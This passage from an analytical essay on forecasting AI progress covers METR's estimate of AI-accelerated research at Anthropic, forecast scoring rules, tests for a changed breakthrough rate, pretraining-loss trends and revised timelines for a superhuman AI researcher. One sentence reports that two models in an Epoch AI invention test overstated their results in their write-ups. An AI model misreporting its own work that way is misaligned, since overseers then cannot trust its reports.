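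The index can't show whether AI labour caused the later acceleration, because new methods can also make the index rise faster. Epoch AI found that reasoning models seem to have done this. Attributing the acceleration to AI labour requires evidence from inside the company, most of which readers can't see. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

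The 80% is therefore an expert judgement that outsiders can't check. Anthropic's view was not far from METR's overall conclusion. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's models from mid-July might already have crossed its early warning threshold. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR and Anthropic relied on much of the same data.

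### From faster progress to research labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled research labour. Cotra reasons that part of the growth in capability comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to become perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for algorithmic progress, and compute hasn't changed, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas.

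Kwa worked in the opposite direction in July, starting from the eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that research progress scales with labour to the power of about 0.55, which gives 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times the old pace. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, as weak evidence from an earlier METR experiment suggests, the same calculation gives about 1.5 times the old pace. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

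Both calculations use an exponent of about a half for labour, and changing it would move their results in opposite directions. With an exponent of one third, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would take almost 16 times the labour instead of about 6, while Kwa's 2.8-fold increase in labour would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. Good independent measurements of labour and progress at the same laboratory would therefore help show which exponent is right.

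In the meantime, a forecaster can try several values. The next table starts from a past rate of 0.1 breakthroughs a year, defines effort as the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute, and holds compute constant. As before, λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work.

| Increase in research labour | Chance of a breakthrough in a year if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 1 |
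|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2-fold | 11% | 13% |
| 4-fold | 13% | 18% |
| 10-fold | 16% | 27% |

Even a tenfold increase in labour less than triples the chance. The value of λ may also depend on the form the labour takes. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes, which shouldn't duplicate effort the way hiring ten times as many people would. Thousands of copies of one model, working separately, could easily try the same ideas. The past rate should come from a period before AI did much of the research, or the forecaster will count AI's contribution twice.

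### Activity, speed-up and breakthroughs

Companies also publish figures that can rise without research progressing any faster, such as the share of work led by AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If people lead 100 projects and Claude then starts 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the projects (35 of 135), even though the important work proceeds at the same speed as before.

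If Claude had instead taken over 26% of the existing work, and all the work came in fixed proportions, people could finish at most 1.35 times as much (1 / 0.74). This is consistent with METR's larger estimate because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The 26% figure helps track how quickly people are handing over work, but converting it into a speed-up requires knowing what work people would have done otherwise.

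Counts of code are an even less direct measure of results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Under Kwa's square-root rule, a 180% increase in code would mean a 67% increase in output, more than twice the increase in releases. This suggests that the rule could overstate the increase in output, though ordinary software companies differ from AI laboratories.

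Workers' own impressions are weak evidence of how much AI increases their output. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was a fourfold increase in output from the company's Mythos Preview model, and that Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower. By October, according to Brinsa, staff answering informal polls put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. These estimates can even be wrong about the direction. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made their tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now, but considers its newer data very weak evidence of how much. In a later review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail.

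AI systems did much less well when tested directly on invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

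This is one task, but it fits what METR heard at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". AI can speed up a laboratory considerably by helping people test their ideas, even if it rarely produces the best ideas itself.

A team can run many more experiments without a proportional increase in breakthroughs. In a hypothetical example, a team runs 100 experiments a month, each with a 1% chance of a breakthrough, so it expects one a month. It skips weaker ideas because each would take a day or two to set up. One researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip ideas for this reason. AI then lets the team run 300 experiments a month, but the extra 200 each have only a 0.1% chance of success. The number of experiments triples, but the expected number of breakthroughs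 rises only from 1 to 1.2.

METR mainly measures how fast a capability index rises, and many small improvements can raise that index without any breakthrough. So a forecaster shouldn't double the predicted rate of breakthroughs just because the index is rising twice as fast.

### Mathematics in late 2026

In mathematics, AI has produced results that would pass almost any threshold. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day.

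Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI had already proved in October that quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

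These four results arrived within 40 days. The number of mathematicians can't have grown nearly enough in 2026 to explain this, so a forecast based on headcount would have missed it. The results also shared a cause, because a few companies' models had become good enough to attack many hard problems at once. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are another case of multiple discovery, since two laboratories got similar tools at about the same time.

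A base-rate forecast would also have done badly. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the roughly 26 years to the end of 2025. With the Jeffreys prior, that record gives about a 6% chance of at least one more solution in 2026, and about a 1% chance for the Riemann hypothesis if the six open problems were equally likely to be solved.

Metaculus users' earlier forecasts gave no reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They had put a 38% chance on AI solving the next Millennium problem, without specifying a date. The median date of December 2035 was for an AI system working independently, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude's approach.

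Experts still disagree about how soon the next famous problem will be solved, even after seeing the recent results. In a blog post on 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, stood by his prediction that he won't live to see one.

Forecasts of the general pace were also too low, but they were more informative. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI at Anthropic. In November 2025, Greenblatt calculated that the trend in task length would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 12-hour tasks by about March, so if the two figures are comparable,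 most of the year's expected growth came in its first few months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd likewise thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

These forecasters correctly expected AI to improve steadily and to speed up research, but they underestimated by how much. Forecasters can measure this kind of error and use it to correct their next forecast, as several did after METR's report. But these are only a handful of forecasts, and some of the boldest cannot be judged yet. In May 2026, for example, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave at least a 60% chance that AI research would be possible with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Even a perfect forecast of the general pace would not have shown that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved before P versus NP.

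### Why proofs are a favourable case

Mathematics suits AI systems partly because a computer can check a formal proof. If a model produces 1,000 attempts at a proof and only one is correct, the proof checker Lean will reject the other 999 with little computation. The model can therefore succeed even when almost all its attempts are wrong.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 attempts are new training methods, again with one good one, and that a small experiment wrongly favours 5% of the bad ones. The laboratory then has about 50 bad methods that look promising, and needs larger, more expensive training runs to find the good one. It may also have discarded the good one, since a method like the Transformer can show most of its advantage only at scale. More inference compute produces more candidates without adding the computing power needed to test them.

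The famous problems also came with exact statements, whereas AI researchers often have to decide which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. Their work is closer to the discoveries that Rescher said nobody can describe beforehand. Companies also announce their models' successes more readily than their failures, so the results of late 2026 don't give a success rate per attempt.

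Some AI research resembles proving theorems. Making a program run faster without changing its output, or training a small model to a fixed score in less time, gives a clear result at modest cost. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI to speed up this work first. The overall benefit depends on how much of the remaining progress needs expensive experiments or human judgement, and the mathematical results can't show that.

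## Scoring forecasts and noticing that the rate has changed

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but someone who gave it a 1% chance may have been well calibrated and unlucky. Telling bad luck from bad judgement takes many forecasts and a scoring rule chosen before the results come in. If forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the event rate may have changed.

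### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The usual scoring rule for single events is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they actually believe.

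When events are rare, however, a forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen scores very well until something does. Suppose three forecasters each give the same answer every year for ten years, and the only breakthrough comes in the tenth year.

| Forecast each year | Average score after nine years | Average score after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 |
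| 30% | 0.090 | 0.130 |

If a decade's only breakthrough comes in the tenth year, a forecaster who always answers 0% has a perfect record for nine years, then falls narrowly behind one who always answers 10%. The 0% forecaster still scores better than one who took the possibility seriously but overestimated it at 30%. If the true chance is 10% a year, about 35% of decades have no breakthrough, and in those decades nobody can beat the 0% forecaster.

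The Brier score also barely distinguishes a small probability from a tiny one. In the thousand-project example with ten successes, forecasting 1% for every project scores 0.0099 and forecasting 0% scores 0.0100. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so forecasting 0% for something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score suits breakthroughs better because the difference between 0% and 1% matters a great deal to anyone preparing for one.

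A raw score means little without a comparison. In the ten-year example, the natural benchmark is a constant forecast of 10%, which scores 0.090. A forecaster who said 5% in the quiet years and 50% in the tenth would average 0.027, which is 70% lower, because they could tell which year was different.

### Scoring counts and indices

A forecaster can give a 90% range for a count. The simplest check on such ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the actual number. Coverage also tests the assumption that projects succeed or fail independently. If a thousand independent projects are expected to produce 10 successes, a 90% range of 5 to 15 is about right. If the projects instead all depend on a tool that works in half of all years, that range contains the total in only about 8% of years, even though the expected number is still 10.

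Scoring forecasts only by coverage rewards vagueness, since a range from 0 to 1,000 never misses. The interval score, where lower is better, corrects this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for any miss. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the count falls outside. The range from 5 to 15 then scores 10 when the count is 12 and 50 when it is 17. A range from 0 to 40 scores 40 in both cases.

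For an index, the error in the growth rate is usually more informative than the error in the final level. METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 7 months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's updated estimate for models from 2024 onwards as a doubling about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year. A forecaster who used the old rate while the new one applied would be too low by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 11 after two, although the error in the growth rate is the same in both cases, because growth was twice as fast as expected on a logarithmic scale.

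Growth rates can also be measured more reliably than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people to attempt the harder tasks.

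### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the following year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. The survey had 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were:

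| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

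These are good forecasts, although late information contributed to their success. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7%, and the organisers added such results to the survey a few weeks after it opened.

The respondents did less well on questions about whether a threshold would be crossed. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for autonomy risk, and 30% that it would raise its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% to every question. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents by, but they show that the same people can score very differently on different kinds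 of question.

Revenue was the largest forecasting error. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the stated figure, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold from the correct one. The forecasters therefore underestimated growth by a factor of about 1.4, and the outdated starting figure accounts for the rest of the error.

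Respondents overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### The 2022 tournament

The record over three years is much worse. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

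| Outcome in AI | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. If the Olympiad question is treated as a yes-or-no event, the Brier scores are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, which are similar even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability. The logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, separate the groups more clearly.

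The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the four failures were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and it would be hard to believe that their forecasts had any value. Someone who gave those advances a 2.3% chance, and expected them to produce all four results together, would have been surprised only once.

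Across all 38 questions, including ones on climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The review attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The 0% forecaster had the same advantage for nine years. The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

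### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

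Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. He did better on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with an 80% success rate. He predicted about six hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters predicted three, and AI systems reached three hours in April.

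By Todd's count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals and two missed on the slow side. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time if those were 90% intervals, and about 26% of the time if they were 80% intervals. Some of the questions also run to the end of 2026 or later. His results alone wouldn't prove overconfidence, but his misses are in the same direction as everyone else's.

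His diagnosis is more useful than the tally. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is reasonable when both are plausible, but the forecast will be wrong whichever trend holds. Forecasters kept making this kind of mistake. Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by early March she was already describing those about software engineering as "much too conservative", according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 448*.

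The company leaders have a real advantage because they see unreleased models, but their good record should be interpreted with some caution. Someone who always predicts very fast progress will also look good in any period when progress speeds up. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance, and that deadline is still a few months away.

### Dates, growth rates and firsts

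These records mix three kinds of question that should be scored separately. When a question asks for the date a score will reach a threshold, the forecast's error depends on both the mistake about growth and the distance to the threshold. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 7 months and it is actually 3.5, a score two doublings away arrives 7 months earlier than forecast, and a score eight doublings away arrives 28 months earlier. Someone who forecasts only nearby thresholds can therefore look much more accurate than someone who assumes the same growth rate but forecasts distant ones.

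Forecasters have no trend to extend when an event has never happened before. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having genuinely new ideas. He underestimated how fast FrontierMath scores would grow, but his larger error was about what a high score would mean.

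The reviews don't establish that totals are easier to forecast than single results, because the same people never forecast both for the same set of results. The good forecasts for 2025 were of continuous measures over one year. The 2022 forecasts of continuous measures covered three years and did badly. How far ahead people forecast may therefore matter as much as whether they forecast a single result or a total.

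Pooling forecasts doesn't remove an error that the forecasters share. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's because personal errors partly cancelled out, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. If 421 people all expect too little progress, adding a thousand more like them won't correct the error.

A wrong rate is easier to notice from the total number of breakthroughs than from the scores of individual forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 open problems a 4% chance of being solved this year, when the true chance is 12%. The average Brier score should be about 0.112, compared with 0.106 for someone who knew the true chance, a difference too small to notice in one year's results. But the forecaster expects two solutions in total and should see about six. If the 4% were right and the problems independent,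 six or more would be solved less than 2% of the time.

### A test for a changed rate

Suppose breakthroughs have arrived at 0.1 a year, and then two arrive in two years. A forecaster wants to know whether the rate has risen to 1 a year. Under a Poisson process, the probability of exactly two events in two years is

(2μ)² × e^(−2μ) / 2

This probability is 27.1% if μ is 1 and 1.64% if μ is 0.1, so the two events are about 16.5 times as likely at the faster rate.

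Converting that ratio into a probability that the rate has changed requires a prior. If the forecaster had given the faster rate a 10% chance beforehand, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 16.5 gives 16.5 to 9, or a probability of about 65%. A prior of 1% would give 14%, and a prior of 50% would give 94%. The next table keeps the 10% prior and changes the number of breakthroughs.

| Breakthroughs in two years | How much likelier at the faster rate | Chance that the rate is now 1 a year |
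|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 times | 2% |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 16% |
| 2 | 16.5 times | 65% |
| 3 | 165 times | 95% |

After two breakthroughs, the chance of at least one more in the next year rises from 15% to about 44% (0.65 × 63% + 0.35 × 9.5%). The forecaster can keep both rates, with their new weights, without having to decide whether the rate has changed.

The test assumes that the two breakthroughs are independent. If one new tool produced both, they are closer to a single event, and the second row of the table applies. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released at almost the same time, should change a forecaster's estimate less than two unrelated surprises would.

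Loosening the threshold for what counts as a breakthrough makes the calculation misleading. Suppose the old rate of 0.1 a year covers only advances as large as the Transformer, but the forecaster now also counts smaller ones, which have always arrived at 0.5 a year. Two of these smaller advances in two years are only 1.5 times as likely at a rate of 1 as at 0.5. The 10% prior that the rate has risen to 1 should therefore increase to 14%, not to the 65% obtained by using the old rate of 0.1.

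Choosing the start date afterwards is just as damaging. If breakthroughs occur at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, a particular two-year period has a 1.8% chance of containing at least two, but the chance that some two-year period within twenty years does is about 26%. A forecaster who notices a cluster and starts counting at its first event will quote the 1.8% when the relevant probability is the 26%.

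The solution is to treat the cluster as a sign that the rate may have changed, then test that on later events. In its original report on task lengths, METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only six models supported the faster estimate. Later models confirmed it, and they are much stronger evidence than the first six because METR had described the possible change before they existed.

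It also helps to check whether a change in rate appears in a second measure. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, and found one in three of them but not in the fourth, WeirdML V2. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. If so, the acceleration is real but narrower than the other three measures imply.

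### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pachocki released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main stage of training, but before the later stages that teach it to reason and follow instructions. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step.

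Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. They left an unreleased model out of the fit. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

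The February date came from the data, so the warning about start dates applies. Still, a sevenfold change in slope is hard to explain by a lucky choice of date if the measurements are sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes two doubts about them: OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into units, starting with GPT-4o. If the new units were longer and so harder to predict, the record could omit some real progress in 2024 and make the old trend look flatter than it was. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the result.

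Another explanation is that the numbers are right but the pace has not changed for good. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the slow and fast periods should be considered together. By the fitted slopes, loss fell by roughly 0.19 between late 2022 and late 2026, or about 0.05 a year, which is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one.

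The data to date don't distinguish a catch-up from a lasting acceleration, because both predict a steep fall in 2026. If it is a catch-up, progress should slow in 2027 once OpenAI has used up its backlog, while a lasting acceleration would continue. A forecaster could write down both predictions now and score them in a year. In the meantime, Anthropic's record offers a partial check. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account fairly well.

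Broader measures of capability show no break in early 2026. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index changed slope when OpenAI's loss did, so a forecaster tracking only those indices would have missed whatever happened to OpenAI's pretraining that year. Loss and capability can change separately because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster tracking only loss would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that getting better at this can raise test scores without much change in loss.

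### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

On 10 November 2026, two weeks before METR's analysis of loss, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group counts AI as a superhuman AI researcher roughly once a company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

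The evidence that moved them most was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they read as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Their fastest model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
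| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but they aren't five separate pieces of evidence because they draw heavily on the same company and the same assessment. An error in METR's estimate would shift several of them at once.

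The speed-up was forecast at 4%, but how far it should change someone's views depends more on the reliability of METR's estimate than on how surprising it was. An example with invented inputs shows why. Suppose the speed-up had a 40% chance under a rival model, and a forecaster had put 10% on that model beforehand. The result is ten times as likely under the rival model, which raises that model's probability to 53%. But METR estimated the speed-up with wide uncertainty and didn't observe it directly. If there was a 20% chance that an assessment would report such a speed-up even where none existed, the report had a 52% chance under the rival model and a 23% chance under the original one, and the rival model's probability rises only to 20%.

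Other explanations don't involve AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's histories on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Although each company sped up once, the best score across the industry didn't speed up twice. Most people attribute OpenAI's change to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may be the same improvement arriving a year later.

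Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different groups of models in *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that the scores also fit a jump when the Mythos model arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That is a smaller acceleration than the 1.9 times in METR's main estimate. A late arrival of reasoning training would leave Anthropic on a steeper but steady line through 2027, whereas if AI labour is the cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve.

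Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. That is a reason to treat the new dates as tentative, since what to expect next depends on the cause of the error. Their record still deserves some weight. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, although the estimate is the AI Futures Project's own.

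### Why other forecasts are later

Many forecasters still expect slower progress, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. A February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa, included in METR's *Notes*, put the automation of 99% of AI research and development at around 2032. Kwa made that forecast before most of the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, and a company might prefer AI researchers to people well before the last few percent of the work was automated. Forecasts of AI that can do every job, including physical ones, depend on further advances.

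*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the evidence itself by comparing forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the AI systems their own staff use. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's task lengths were 33 times as long as the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The task lengths forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The gap could exist because real work is messier than a benchmark, but it is harder to dismiss if it is widening, because that would mean growth on benchmarks overstates growth in useful research. However, four months is a short time to measure whether the gap is widening.

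Single dates also make disagreements look larger than they are. Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance that some form of AI will arrive by the end of 2030. Another gives it 30% and spreads the other 70% evenly over the following fifty years. The first forecaster's median date is before the end of 2030 and the second's is in 2045, so a 25-point difference in probability looks like a disagreement of about fifteen years. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median.

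Past accuracy doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Both forecasts can still be scored. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 can be scored sooner, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies do slow down, the lack of such a researcher won't count against it.
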